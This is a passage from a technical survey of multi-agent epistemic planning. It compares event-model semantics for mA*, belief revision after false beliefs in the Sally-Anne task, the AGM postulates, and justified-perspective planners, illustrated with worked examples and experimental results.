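Pham, Izmirlioglu and colleagues (2023), in *A New Semantics for Action Language mA∗*, keep the statements of the language and replace the event models behind them with edge-conditioned ones. For a world-changing action, agent $i$ has a loop at the actual event where the condition of the statement "$i$ observes the action" is true, and an arrow to "nothing happens" where it is false. The models for sensing and announcements now have these arrows from the event "the fact is true":

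- to itself, if $i$ is a full or partial observer,
- to "the fact is false", if $i$ is a partial observer,
- to "nothing happens", if $i$ is neither.

The arrows from "the fact is false" mirror these. World-changing actions still have two events, and sensing and announcements still have three. A program has to build each model only once, because the model no longer depends on the state.

In the coin-box plan, B now believes that C saw A open the box, and after the peek he believes that C knows that A has looked. Pham and colleagues describe a version in which A wants B to believe this. If A wants to keep the peek secret, however, B's belief is a risk, because B has no reason to keep quiet about the peek in front of C. The modeller can prevent the misunderstanding by adding one statement, that B observes A distracting C, so that B knows C is looking away.

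Pham and colleagues prove the general principle for world-changing actions. A full observer who believes that another agent also observes the action comes to believe that the other agent has learned its effect. If she believes the other agent does not observe it, her beliefs about that agent's beliefs do not change.

Buckingham and colleagues repair the language differently. They sort the agents into classes separately in each world and build an ordinary event model with one event for each different audience, plus "nothing happens". An event can occur only in worlds with its own audience. For the window, this gives the same three events as Bolander's smallest ordinary model, but a program derives them from the state, so nobody has to know the end of the story in advance. However, the program has to build a new model for every state.

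They also give an example with an announcement. A learns over the phone that $p$ is true, and B, who has secretly tapped the phone, hears it too. A believes that B knows nothing of the call. At the end both know $p$, but A believes that B does not know whether $p$ is true. This differs from the story of the window, in which Anne wrongly believes that Sally is mistaken.

Buckingham and colleagues leave open whether their updates always keep beliefs within KD45. Conditional arrows can violate KD45 if an agent is unsure whether she is watching. Suppose Sally is watching Anne but is half asleep, so she considers two worlds possible, one in which she sees Anne and one in which she does not. After the transfer, she believes the marble is in the box. But in the second world she believes it is in the basket, so she does not believe that she believes it is in the box. The modeller therefore has to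 make sure that agents always know whether they are watching.

### Observing actions, agents, facts or places

The methods differ in what an agent observes. An agent observes an action in mA∗, another agent in Bolander's method, and a fact in the method of Engesser and colleagues. In the Wumpus dungeon, what the hunters notice depends on which rooms they are in.

| What an agent observes | Easy to express | Hard or impossible to express |
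|---|---|---|
| Actions | different audiences for different actions, and seeing an action without its result | half-seeing a change in the world |
| Agents | watching someone who does not watch back, at any depth of belief | seeing an action without its result, and changes that nobody brings about |
| Facts | changes with any cause, and the difference between knowledge and belief | seeing that someone is not looking without knowing what she believes |
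| Places | observation that changes whenever people move | two people in one place, only one of whom is paying attention |

Observing an agent and observing a fact lead to different beliefs when Sally reaches the window only after Anne has moved the marble. In Bolander's approach, Sally now sees Anne and will notice whatever Anne does next, but she still believes that the marble is in the basket. In Engesser and colleagues' approach, Sally observes whether the marble is in the basket when she looks in, so she learns that it is not there. Bolander's result is right if the basket and the box have lids, and Engesser and colleagues' if Sally can see into them. A modeller who needs both cases has to specify whether Sally sees Anne, the marble or both.

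If the marble rolls out of the basket by itself, there is no agent $i$ for $do(i, \varphi)$, so Sally has nobody to watch. Observation of facts can handle this case because it does not matter who or what caused the change. However, the lists of Engesser and colleagues stop at second-order beliefs, so they cannot record that Sally, at the window, knows that Anne thinks Sally is mistaken.

Statements about actions are the most flexible, because their conditions can mention any fact, including where people are or whom they are watching. But the modeller has to write them for every action, and mA∗ doesn't allow partial observers of actions that change the world. Suppose Sally hears the lid of the box from the next room, so she knows Anne has either put the marble in or only looked inside. In mA∗, the modeller must treat her either as fully observing the move or as believing that nothing happened.

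The suspicious Sally fits neither class, so $do$ and $oc$ cannot represent her. Buckingham and colleagues leave for later work the case of agents who are unsure whether an action has occurred. A modeller who wants to include her still has to draw the event model by hand.

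## What happens when a misled agent learns the truth

The psychologists stop the story when Sally comes back, before she looks for her marble. If she then opened the box, she would see her mistake and change her mind. But in ordinary event models, she ends up believing every statement, true or false.

### Sally opens the box

After Anne's transfer the state has two worlds. In the actual world, $w_0$, the marble is in the box, but Sally's only arrow leads to $w_1$, where it is in the basket. Suppose Anne now tells Sally truthfully that the marble is in the box. The event model has a single event, with the precondition $x$ and a loop for both agents. The update goes as follows:

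- Worlds: $x$ is true at $w_0$ and false at $w_1$, so only $w_0$ can pair with the event.
- Facts: nothing changes.
- Anne's arrows: she had a loop at $w_0$ and keeps it.
- Sally's arrows: her arrow led to $w_1$, which is gone, so she has none.

An agent without arrows believes everything, so Sally now believes that the marble is in the box, that it is in the basket and that it is in neither. She therefore believes a contradiction, written $B_S\,\bot$. Anne's loop leads to the same world, so Anne believes that Sally believes a contradiction, written $B_A B_S\,\bot$.

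Opening the box herself does not help Sally. The action has two events, "Sally finds the marble", with the precondition $x$, and "Sally finds the box empty", with the precondition $\neg x$. She can tell them apart, so she has only a loop at each. After finding the marble, she could have an arrow only to the pair of $w_1$ and "Sally finds the marble", which does not exist because $x$ is false at $w_1$. Son, Pham and Pontelli (2024), in *On Dealing with False Beliefs and Maintaining KD45n Property*, show the same breakdown with an agent who believes that a coin shows tails, looks at it and sees heads.

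A planner that ignores this problem will find bad plans. Suppose Sally is misled about where the marble is, and the goal is for her to believe it is in the box. Telling her leaves her with no arrows, so she believes every statement. This meets the goal, but it would equally meet the goal that she believes the marble is not in the box. No later action can fix this, because product update only combines existing arrows and never adds one where an agent has none.

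### Which actions cause the breakdown

Sally's state and both event models satisfy KD45, but the updated state violates condition D because she has no arrow from the actual world. The update preserves the other conditions, so it can break KD45 only by leaving an agent with no arrows from some world.

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, points out that, by contrast, a state that satisfies S5 still does so after an S5 action, such as a truthful public announcement. This is because every world and every event has a loop for every agent, so every world-event pair has one too. An agent who considers the actual world possible cannot lose all her worlds by learning something true, but Sally can because she mistakenly rules out the actual world.

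Anne's transfer kept Sally's beliefs consistent because both of its events can happen in any world. Consistency is also preserved if, in every world, at least one of the events an agent considers possible can happen. An oblivious agent always meets this condition, because "nothing happens" can happen in any world. Anne can therefore mislead Sally any number of times without making Sally's beliefs inconsistent, but they can become inconsistent when Sally learns the truth.

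*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* describes two ways for an agent to stay consistent when she gets news that contradicts her beliefs. She can reject the news, or accept it and give up the old beliefs that conflict with it. Rejection makes sense if Sally thinks Anne may be lying, but not if Sally can see the marble herself. The second way is called belief revision, and researchers have built it into epistemic states in several forms.

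### Keeping a less plausible world in reserve

Sally's beliefs break down when she learns the truth because she has no possible world left that fits what she has learned. Plausibility models avoid this by keeping such a world available to her. Baltag and Smets describe these models in *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008), and Andersen, Bolander and Jensen use them for single-agent planning in *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (2013).

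A plausibility model has two relations for each agent. One links the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, and the other ranks worlds by how plausible the agent finds them. The agent knows what is true in all the worlds she cannot tell from the actual one, and believes what is true in the most plausible of them. Event models have the same two relations. After an action, the pair $(w, e)$ is more plausible than $(v, f)$ in either of two cases:

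- $e$ is more plausible than $f$, or
- $e$ and $f$ are equally plausible, and $w$ is more plausible than $v$.

This rule is the action-priority update, so called because the ranking of events takes precedence over the earlier ranking of worlds.

When Anne moves the marble, Sally cannot tell "transfer" from "nothing happens", but she finds "nothing happens" more plausible. After the update, she cannot tell the box world from the basket world, just like the suspicious Sally who was unsure where her marble was. But this Sally ranks the basket world first, so she believes that the marble is in the basket but does not know it. When she opens the box, she rules out the basket world. The box world is now the most plausible one left, so she believes that the marble is in the box. True observations can never eliminate all her worlds, because the actual world is always among those she cannot rule out,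 and a true observation never removes it.

A correction can still replace one false belief with another. Suppose Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box and later to a drawer, both times unseen. Sally considers four courses of events possible:

| Sally's ranking | Which moves took place | Where the marble is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | basket |
| 2 | only the first | box |
| 3 | only the second | drawer |
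| 4 (actual) | both | drawer |

When Sally finds the basket empty, the first row drops out and she believes, again wrongly, that the marble is in the box. She believes that it is in the drawer only after she finds the box empty too. A planner could delete two of these four worlds as unreachable when Sally was oblivious, but now it has to keep any that she may need later. The modeller also has to supply the ranking. If Sally thought Anne likely to use the drawer, she would look there first.

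In an example from Andersen and colleagues, an agent tries to pay for a beer by card although she believes that her account is empty. The payment normally goes through only if there is money in the account. Less plausibly, the card reader malfunctions and the payment fails either way. If the payment fails, she still believes that the account is empty but allows for a malfunction. If it goes through, only worlds with money in the account remain, and she knows that she was wrong. In a KD45 model, she would not have considered any such world possible, and the successful payment would have left her believing everything.

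### Changing the belief itself

The planner in *A general multi-agent epistemic planner based on higher-order belief change* (Wan, Fang and Liu, 2021) represents the epistemic state as a KD45 formula in a special form, instead of as worlds and arrows. The formula lists the alternatives each agent considers possible, what each agent considers possible within those alternatives, and so on. The planner changes the formula by belief update when an action changes the world, and by belief revision when there is new information about a world that has stayed the same.

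When Anne has moved the marble, the formula amounts to $x \land B_A\,x \land B_S\,t$. Sally then opens the box, so the new information is $B_S\,x$. The planner cannot simply add it, because Sally would believe that the marble is in two places. It revises what stands inside Sally's belief operator instead, replacing $t$ with $x$, and gets

$$x \land B_A\,x \land B_S\,x.$$

The same step also revises beliefs about other agents' beliefs, which is what "higher-order" in the title refers to. If Sally learns that Anne believes the marble is in the box, the planner revises $B_S B_A\,t$ to $B_S B_A\,x$. The planner doesn't have to keep a spare possible world for this, but the modeller has to state what each agent learns from an action, including what Anne learns about Sally if Anne is watching.

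For Engesser and colleagues, who track true and mere beliefs, a correction is simpler still. Sally starts to observe whether the marble is in the basket, and this action has two direct effects:

$$\neg\mathit{TBA}_S\,t \;\triangleright\; \mathit{TBA}_S\,t \qquad\qquad \mathit{MBA}_S\,t \;\triangleright\; \mathit{MBA}_S\,t$$

The first makes her belief correct if it was not, and the second turns a mere belief into an observation. Both apply if she had a false belief, only the second if she had a lucky belief, and only the first if she had no belief. In every case, she ends up knowing where the marble is. The old belief cannot conflict with the new one because the action overwrites the two entries that recorded it.

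When Sally learns the truth, Anne's view of her changes only if Anne notices. If Anne rightly believes that Sally is mistaken but is not watching when Sally opens the box, Anne's belief stays the same and becomes false, just as Sally's did when Anne moved the marble. Engesser and colleagues have a separate action in which several agents start to observe a fact together and observe one another doing so. If Sally and Anne perform it, Anne learns that Sally now knows the truth.

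In Engesser and colleagues' method, an agent can correct a belief only by observing the fact in question, because the only epistemic actions are starting and ceasing to observe. Anne cannot correct Sally's belief by telling her where the marble is, and Sally cannot learn that the marble is in the box or the drawer without learning which.

### How mA∗ came to correct false beliefs

The action language mA∗ did not at first cover this case. In the 2015 version, then called mA+, Baral and colleagues state that an agent cannot use a sensing action to discover that she is wrong, or an announcement to correct someone else. They explain that the language deals only with belief and does not distinguish it from knowledge.

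The 2022 version does correct false beliefs, in a separate step before the product update. If a full observer is wrong about the fact that an action reveals, the program replaces all her arrows from the actual world with a loop there. When Sally opens the box, it replaces her arrow from $w_0$ to $w_1$ with a loop at $w_0$. The update preserves the loop, so she then believes that the marble is in the box.

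However, Sally ends up with too many beliefs, because the loop leads only to the actual world and she comes to believe everything that is true there. Son and colleagues give an example with two facts, which here are the locations of the marble and Anne's umbrella. Anne knows that the marble is in the box, but Sally believes it is in the basket. Neither of them knows that the umbrella is in the hall. When Anne tells Sally that the marble is in the box, the actual world becomes the only one Sally considers possible. She therefore also comes to believe that the umbrella is in the hall, although nobody mentioned it and Anne did not know it.

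Son and colleagues therefore change product update itself, by adding two rules for arrows:

1. If an agent would have no arrow from a new world but has a loop at the event, she gets a loop at that world.
2. If two new worlds both get loops in this way, and the agent's arrows linked the two old worlds only indirectly, through other worlds, she also gets arrows between the new ones, provided that her arrows between the events allow it.

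In the example, two worlds remain after the announcement, one with the umbrella in the hall and one with it elsewhere. The first rule adds a loop for Sally at each. Before the announcement, her arrows from both led to the same basket worlds, so the second rule also adds arrows for her between the two remaining worlds. She now believes that the marble is in the box but is still unsure whether the umbrella is in the hall. Son and colleagues prove that, under the new update, full observers of a sensing action or a truthful announcement always correct their false beliefs about what it reveals, and that the update preserves KD45 for the event models of mA∗.

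Shortly afterwards, *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA* (Son, 2024) presented a case in which the second rule makes an agent lose a true belief. Suppose Sally is wrong about the marble but is sure, correctly, that the umbrella is in the hall. Anne still does not know where the umbrella is. Sally's arrows from both box worlds now lead to the same basket world, where the umbrella is in the hall, so the second rule connects the box worlds. As a result, when Sally learns where the marble is, she stops believing that the umbrella is in the hall.

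The second rule also makes it unsafe for planners to delete unreachable worlds. Suppose Anne knows that the umbrella is in the hall, but Sally is unsure where it is. Product update has left behind a world where the marble is in the box and the umbrella is not in the hall. This world is unreachable, because Anne rules it out and all Sally's arrows lead to worlds where the marble is in the basket. If the planner keeps it, the second rule connects it with the actual world, and Sally remains unsure about the umbrella. If the planner deletes it, Sally again learns where the umbrella is from an announcement about the marble.

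### Standards for a good correction

A correction can thus teach an agent too much or make her forget too much. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published a list of standards for belief revision in 1985, known from their initials as the AGM postulates. They concern a single agent who learns $p$. Expansion means adding $p$ to the agent's beliefs, with everything that follows, and removing nothing. Revision must satisfy the following:

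| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | The agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs. |
| Success | She believes $p$. |
| Inclusion | She believes nothing that expansion would not give her. |
| Vacuity | If she did not believe $\neg p$, she keeps everything that expansion would give her. |
| Consistency | Her beliefs are consistent, unless $p$ is itself a contradiction. |
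| Extensionality | Logically equivalent news has the same effect. |
| Superexpansion and subexpansion | Revising by "$p$ and $q$" gives the same result as revising by $p$ and then expanding by $q$, if $q$ does not contradict what she believes after the first step. |

Later postulates concern an agent who learns $p$ and then $q$. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four in 1997, and Jin and Thielscher discussed the fifth in 2007:

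- DP1: if $q$ implies $p$, learning $p$ first makes no difference.
- DP2: if $q$ contradicts $p$, learning $p$ first makes no difference.
- DP3: if learning $q$ alone would make her believe $p$, she believes $p$ at the end.
- DP4: if learning $q$ alone would not make her believe $\neg p$, she does not believe $\neg p$ at the end.
- Independence: if learning $q$ alone would not make her believe $\neg p$, she believes $p$ at the end.

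*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts both lists to epistemic states with several agents. The new information is always that one agent comes to believe something about the world. The postulates compare only what agents believe about the world and don't constrain their beliefs about beliefs. The consistency postulate becomes two requirements. The corrected agent must end up with consistent beliefs, and so must everyone else whose beliefs were consistent before.

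Expansion in this setting uses a copy of the state. The arrows of the agent who learns $p$ lead only to worlds in the copy where $p$ holds. The other agents' arrows lead to the original, so their beliefs do not change. All of Sally's arrows lead to worlds where the marble is not in the box. If she learns that it is in the box, expansion leaves her with no arrows and she believes every statement, so her beliefs must be revised instead.

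### Correcting Sally at Anne's expense

The simplest operator that Thielscher and Son study is full-meet revision. If the news does not contradict the agent's beliefs, full-meet revision is the same as expansion. Otherwise, it discards the whole state and expands a blank one, in which every combination of facts is a world and no agent rules any of them out.

If the only question is whether the marble is in the basket or the box, the blank state has two worlds. After the revision, Sally correctly believes that the marble is in the box. But Anne, who put it there, no longer knows where it is. Anne also believes that Sally has no opinion, whereas before she correctly believed that Sally thought it was in the basket.

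Even so, Thielscher and Son prove that full-meet revision satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates. When the news contradicts the corrected agent's beliefs, none of these postulates requires the other agents to keep theirs. Full-meet revision also satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4, but it fails two of the postulates for successive revisions:

- DP2: suppose Sally has no opinion about the marble and Anne knows that it is in the box. If Sally learns that it is in the box, Anne keeps her knowledge. If Sally first hears that it is in the basket, the second piece of news contradicts the first, and the operator wipes out what Anne knows. The false report should have made no difference.
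- Independence: suppose Bob learns that the umbrella is in the hall, and Sally then finds out that she was wrong about the marble. Bob should still believe what he learned, but he loses it.

A more refined operator uses an event model. If the agent considers the news possible, she drops the worlds that contradict it. If she does not, an event changes the facts in the worlds she believes in, as little as possible, to fit the news. When Sally opens the box, the marble moves from the basket to the box in the world she believes in. Everyone else believes nothing happened, so Anne still knows where the marble is. The operator satisfies all the AGM postulates, but it satisfies DP1 and DP2 only under extra conditions.

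DP2 can fail. For example, suppose Sally considers two worlds possible. In the first, the marble is in the basket and the umbrella is in the hall. In the second, the marble is in the box and the umbrella is elsewhere. If she learns that the marble is in the box, she drops the first world and believes that the umbrella is elsewhere. If she instead hears first that the marble is in the basket, she drops the second world. When she then learns that the marble is in the box, the operator changes only the marble's location in the first world, so she believes that the umbrella is in the hall.

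Thielscher and Son also define a simpler version that always rewrites worlds and never drops any. This example contradicts their claim that it satisfies every postulate. If Sally learns straight away that the marble is in the box, the simpler version moves the marble in the first world and leaves the second as it is, so she has no opinion about the umbrella. But the news did not contradict what she believed, so under the vacuity postulate she should conclude that the umbrella is elsewhere.

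### What the agents then believe about each other

The postulates do not cover beliefs about beliefs, so an operator can satisfy them and still give odd results. In both of Thielscher and Son's event models, Sally's arrow from the rewritten world leads to a copy that has not been rewritten. She therefore believes that the marble is in the box, but also believes that she believes it is in the basket. This violates condition 4 of KD45, which requires that if an agent believes something, she believes that she believes it.

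Anne still believes that Sally is wrong about where the marble is. This is the correct result if Sally opened the box in secret, but not if Anne was watching. Thielscher and Son revise one agent's beliefs at a time, so their method can't represent other agents watching. They leave postulates for beliefs about beliefs, and a systematic comparison of announcements, to later work. In the update of Son and colleagues, the event model specifies who is watching. If Anne sees Sally open the box and find the marble, both then have a loop at the actual world, meaning that they consider it possible, and Anne believes that Sally knows where the marble is.

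The methods also differ on what Sally concludes about Anne. With the simpler rewriting operator, Sally believes that Anne still thinks the marble is in the basket, because Sally believed this before and saw nothing about Anne to change it. With a plausibility model, Sally falls back on a world in which Anne moved the marble, so she also believes that Anne knew where it was all along.

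## Deriving beliefs from what each agent has seen

The methods so far store what each agent believes and update it when something happens. A planner can instead keep only a record of the actual state at each step, and work out beliefs from that record when a goal or precondition mentions them. Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky developed this approach, which uses no arrows or event models.

### What an agent sees

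Here a state gives a value to each of a fixed list of variables. In the Sally-Anne story, one variable is the marble's place. Others are whether Sally is in the room and whether the lids of the basket and the box are open. For each agent $i$, the modeller writes a perspective function $O_i$, which takes a state and returns the part of it that $i$ sees. The function must meet three conditions:

1. $O_i(s) \subseteq s$. The agent sees only what is in the state, with its actual values.
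2. $O_i(O_i(s)) = O_i(s)$. Applying the function again removes nothing.
3. If $s \subseteq s'$, then $O_i(s) \subseteq O_i(s')$. Adding information to a state never hides anything.

Otherwise the modeller can write any computation. "Seeing" includes hearing, so in one test problem agents "see" a secret when somebody shouts it in their own room or the next one. In another, the agents are cameras that can turn, and the function uses a camera's position, direction and angle of view to calculate which objects the camera covers.

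*Planning with Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2022) derives knowledge from functions that return the part of a state each agent sees. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true and the agent sees the variables that determine it. To work out what Anne knows about Sally's knowledge, the program applies Sally's function to the part of the state that Anne sees. *Seen Is Believing* (Hu, 2025) gives an example with two cameras and a wall. The first camera sees the second camera and an object, but the wall hides part of the line between them. The first camera therefore does not know whether the second sees the object.

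*What you get is what you see* (2019), which introduced such perspectives, explains that they can never be wrong because a perspective is always part of the actual state. When Sally is out of the room, she has no view of where the marble is.

### The last value seen

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*, gave the agents a memory. Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of justified belief, an agent goes on believing what she saw until she sees evidence against it. The planner keeps the whole sequence of states, $\vec{s} = [s_0, \dots, s_n]$, and computes from it agent $i$'s justified perspective, $f_i(\vec{s})$, which is the sequence of states that $i$ believes took place. For each variable and each time $t$, the program does the following:

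1. It finds the latest time up to $t$ at which $i$ saw the variable.
2. It fills in the value the variable had then, or a blank, written $\bot$, if $i$ has never seen it.
3. It replaces the value with a blank if the variable has since changed and $i$ would now see it if it had not.

The third step applies when an agent looks where she remembers something being and does not find it there. The 2023 definition lacks this step, but the later papers include it.

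Agent $i$ believes a fact if it is true in the last state of $f_i(\vec{s})$. To apply this to Sally and Anne, suppose that an agent in the room sees where the marble is while the lids are open, and that Anne never leaves:

| Time | Event | Marble | Does Sally see it? | Sally believes | Anne believes | Anne believes that Sally believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sally has put the marble in the basket | basket | yes | basket | basket | basket |
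| 1 | Sally goes out | basket | no | basket | basket | basket |
| 2 | Anne moves the marble | box | no | basket | box | basket |
| 3 | Anne shuts the lids | box | no | basket | box | basket |
| 4 | Sally comes back | box | no | basket | box | basket |
| 5 | Sally opens the lids | box | yes | box | box | box |

The modeller says once who sees what, instead of listing observers for each action in the table. Sally's false belief follows from the gap in what she sees between times 0 and 5. When she discovers the change at time 5, the program just fills in the value she now sees, so it avoids the breakdown that occurs with product update.

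The final state alone does not determine what anyone believes. If Sally had watched the move through the open door, the state at time 4 could be the same, but she would believe the marble was in the box. A planner therefore cannot treat two plans as equivalent just because they lead to the same state.

### Beliefs about what others saw

The last column of the table comes from nesting the functions. The formula $B_A B_S\,t$ holds if $t$ is true in the last state of

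$$f_S(f_A(\vec{s})).$$

The program first computes the sequence Anne believes occurred. It then treats this sequence as the actual one and computes what Sally would have seen and remembered in it. Deeper levels of nested belief add more functions.

The method also gives the right beliefs for the story in which Sally watches through a window. Sally sees the move, so the sequence she believes in ends with the marble in the box. But the sequence Anne believes in doesn't include Sally at the window. In that sequence, Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so Anne believes that Sally still thinks it is there.

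Sometimes one agent sees another look at something that she can't see herself at that moment. In an example from the 2023 paper, agent $a$ looks at a coin in a box and steps back, then $b$ looks and sees heads, and then the coin flips to tails. $b$ knows that $a$ looked, but didn't see the coin at that moment. The planner therefore uses the last value $b$ saw before $a$ looked or, if there is none, the first value she saw afterwards. So $b$ believes that $a$ believes the coin shows heads. Hu and colleagues admit that no rule is right in every case. The planner could instead use the value closest in time, or let agents forget.

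The sequence an agent believes in can also be wrong about the past. If Anne leaves before Sally opens the lids, the marble in Sally's sequence stays in the basket until she opens them. Sally therefore believes that Anne still thinks the marble is in the basket, although Anne moved it herself. The model has no step in which Sally infers that somebody must have acted earlier.

### True, false and unknown

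Because a justified perspective may contain blanks, a formula can have one of three values: 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown. The rules are short:

- A statement about variables is unknown if any of them is blank.
- "Not $\varphi$" has the value 1 minus the value of $\varphi$.
- "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" has the lower of the two values.
- "$i$ believes $\varphi$" has the value that $\varphi$ has in $i$'s justified perspective.

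If Bob has never seen the marble, "Bob believes that the marble is in the basket" has the value ½. "Bob does not believe that the marble is in the basket" also has the value ½, though it would be true in a possible-worlds model. A goal that requires ignorance must therefore specify the value ½ explicitly.

The rules also miss truths that hold whatever value fills the blank. For example, they treat "the marble is in the basket and not in the basket" as unknown in Bob's perspective, although it is false for every value. A complete version of the logic avoids this by trying every way of filling the blanks, but the number of ways grows exponentially. The three-valued version runs in polynomial time, and its running time grows only linearly with the number of nested beliefs.

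Both versions let an agent combine observations from different times. If $a$ sees that $x = 1$ and then, when $x$ is out of sight, sees that $y = 1$, she believes that $x + y \geq 0$. She never knew this, because she never saw both variables at once.

### Common belief without common knowledge

Common knowledge is defined like common belief, with "knows" in place of "believes" at every level. Since knowing here requires seeing, two people who never look at the same time cannot have common knowledge of what they saw. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) shows that two such people can still have common belief.

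In one example, a box contains a number $n$, which starts at 2. Agents $a$ and $b$ can look into the box only one at a time, but each always sees whether the other is looking. A hidden third agent can change the number.

| Time | Event | $n$ | $a$ believes | $b$ believes | $a$ believes that $b$ believes | $b$ believes that $a$ believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 2 | $\bot$ | $\bot$ | $\bot$ | $\bot$ |
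| 1 | $a$ looks | 2 | 2 | $\bot$ | $\bot$ | $\bot$ |
| 2 | $a$ stops looking | 2 | 2 | $\bot$ | $\bot$ | $\bot$ |
| 3 | the number drops | 1 | 2 | $\bot$ | $\bot$ | $\bot$ |
| 4 | $b$ looks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At the end, $a$ believes that $n$ is 2 and $b$ believes that it is 1, so both believe that it is below 3. Each also thinks that the other shares her belief about $n$. Since $a$ saw $b$ look and knows of no change, she assumes that $b$ saw a 2. Likewise, $b$ assumes that $a$ saw a 1.

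To check for common belief, the program does not have to follow an endless chain. It starts with the justified perspectives of $a$ and $b$, applies both agents' functions to each, adds any new sequences to the set, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Here it ends with three sequences:

- $a$'s own, in which $n$ is 2 from time 1 onwards,
- $b$'s own, in which $n$ is blank until time 4 and then 1,
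- the one $a$ attributes to $b$, in which $n$ is blank until time 4 and then 2.

The sequence $b$ attributes to $a$ is the same as $b$'s own. (The paper's appendix swaps the two attributed sequences but arrives at the same set.) All three sequences end with $n$ below 3, so $a$ and $b$ have common belief that $n < 3$. They have no common belief about the exact number, although each of them thinks they do.

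In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of variables and the length of the sequence. In all 14 test problems with common belief, the average was below four rounds.

The same paper defines what a group believes when its members pool what they have seen. For each variable, the group uses the most recent observation by any member. If Sally and Anne pooled their observations at time 4, they would believe the marble is in the box, because Anne saw it last. This rule settles conflicts without ranking members by reliability.

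### Predicting what changes out of sight

In the model described so far, an agent assumes that what she cannot see stays as it was. In *Beyond Static Assumptions*, Hu and colleagues replace this assumption with prediction. For each type of variable, the modeller supplies a function that estimates the missing values from the values the agent saw. For a variable that changes steadily, the function fits a straight line through the two nearest observations. For a variable like the marble's location, it returns the last value seen, so the older model is a special case.

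For beliefs to obey KD45, a prediction function must agree with everything the agent observed, and adding its own predictions to the observations must not change the result. If an agent saw 1 at the first step and 3 at the third, the function may predict 2 at the second step and 4 at the fourth. If the 2 is then added to the observations, the function must still predict 4 at the fourth step.

Beliefs about beliefs work as before. In the example of the secret number that rises by one at every step, $c$ left the room and $b$ later heard a lie. $b$ knows which announcements $c$ heard, so $b$ correctly works out that $c$ believes the number is 10. Because $b$ believes the lie, $b$ wrongly concludes that $c$ is mistaken.

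Prediction prevents a false belief when the thing goes on changing in the way the agent expects. It creates one in several situations:

- The thing stops following its pattern. If Sally sees Anne push the basket along a shelf, one metre and then another, she will predict a third. If Anne has stopped, Sally is wrong, whereas a Sally who assumed that nothing changed would be right.
- Somebody breaks the pattern on purpose. In the paper's opening example, police lose sight of a thief's car and go to where its speed should take it. The thief works out their prediction and accelerates, so that the car is somewhere else.
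- One of the observations is a lie, as for $b$.

### What the experiments tested

Hu and colleagues tested the model on a version of Grapevine, a standard problem in which agents in two rooms share secrets or lie about them, and everyone in the same room hears. Agent $a$'s secret is now a number that changes with time. The goals exclude hearing it at the end, so that agents have to rely on memory and prediction. A planner that tried all plans in order of length solved all eleven problems within 73 seconds each. These eight show the range:

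| Goal | Steps in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The number is 5, but $b$ believes 4 | 2 | 0.03 s |
| The number is 7, and $b$ believes 7 | 4 | 0.53 s |
| The number is 7, but $b$ believes 8 | 4 | 0.17 s |
| $c$ believes 10, and $a$ believes that $c$ has no belief about the number | 7 | 65 s |
| $c$ believes 10, and $a$ believes that $c$ believes some other number | 7 | 73 s |
| $b$ predicts a number that follows a quadratic formula | 6 | 10.3 s |
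| $b$ predicts a power of 3 | 2 | 0.03 s |
| $b$ predicts a number that follows a sine curve | 6 | 10.9 s |

In the first problem, $b$ has heard only one value and so assumes that it still holds. The third problem shows how a planner can use prediction to deceive. The true number is the step plus 3, but when $a$ lies, it says the step plus 1. If $a$ lies at step 1 and tells the truth at step 3, $b$ hears 2 and then 6. By extending the line through these points, $b$ predicts 8 at step 4, when the number is 7, even though nobody said 8 and $a$'s last statement was true.

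Prediction added little computing time. Replacing the exact line with a statistical fit raised the average time to evaluate a formula from 0.10 to 0.14 milliseconds. Evaluating a formula with five levels of nested belief took 0.40 milliseconds. The long times in the table come from the number of plans the planner had to try. Finding a seven-step plan required generating about 60,000 nodes.

The experiments give less evidence of how well agents would predict in practice. The modeller told the agents in advance whether the number followed a line, a power or a sine curve, so they only had to work out its parameters. The experiments also included no comparison with another planner, because none handles beliefs of this kind. In a further test, $c$ told $b$ a false value. The ordinary prediction functions misled $b$, but one that took a majority vote among the observations filtered out the false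 value.

### What one value per variable cannot express

A justified perspective gives each variable either one value or a blank, so it cannot record that a few possibilities remain. Suppose there is also a drawer, and Sally comes back and opens only the basket, which is empty. A person would conclude that the marble is in the box or the drawer. In the model, the third step of the calculation erases "basket" and leaves a blank, so it is unknown whether Sally believes even that the marble is *not* in the basket.

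The modeller could instead use a separate yes-or-no variable for each container. Sally then sees that the basket is empty and remembers that the box and the drawer were empty when she last looked, so she believes that the marble is nowhere. Ann likewise could not work out where the Wumpus is from the stench in two rooms, because she does so by ruling out alternatives. Hu notes that a modeller could add statements such as "$x$ is 4 or 5" as separate facts, but would lose much of the method's efficiency and the ability to use continuous quantities.

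Beliefs about others have similar gaps. The value of $B_A B_S\,t$ is unknown when Anne came in late and does not know whether Sally ever saw the marble. The value is also unknown when Anne was there throughout and knows that Sally never saw it. This method therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, although the state with three worlds can.

The planner needs one complete initial state, and every action must have exactly one outcome, so it cannot plan for the father who does not know which of two post offices has the parcel. The modeller can leave an agent ignorant at the start, but only by leaving every value open for her. To give Sally a false belief, the modeller has to start the story early enough for her to see the marble in the basket.

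The model also cannot represent a suspicious Sally, who thinks that Anne may have moved the marble. She would have to consider two locations possible, but the model gives her either a confident belief in one of them or no opinion.

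## Why a plan can be impossible to find

Working out what Sally believes after a given sequence of actions takes a finite number of steps, but a planner also has to choose the actions. The plan existence problem is to decide whether, given a starting epistemic state, a finite set of actions and a goal, some sequence of those actions ends in a state where the goal holds.

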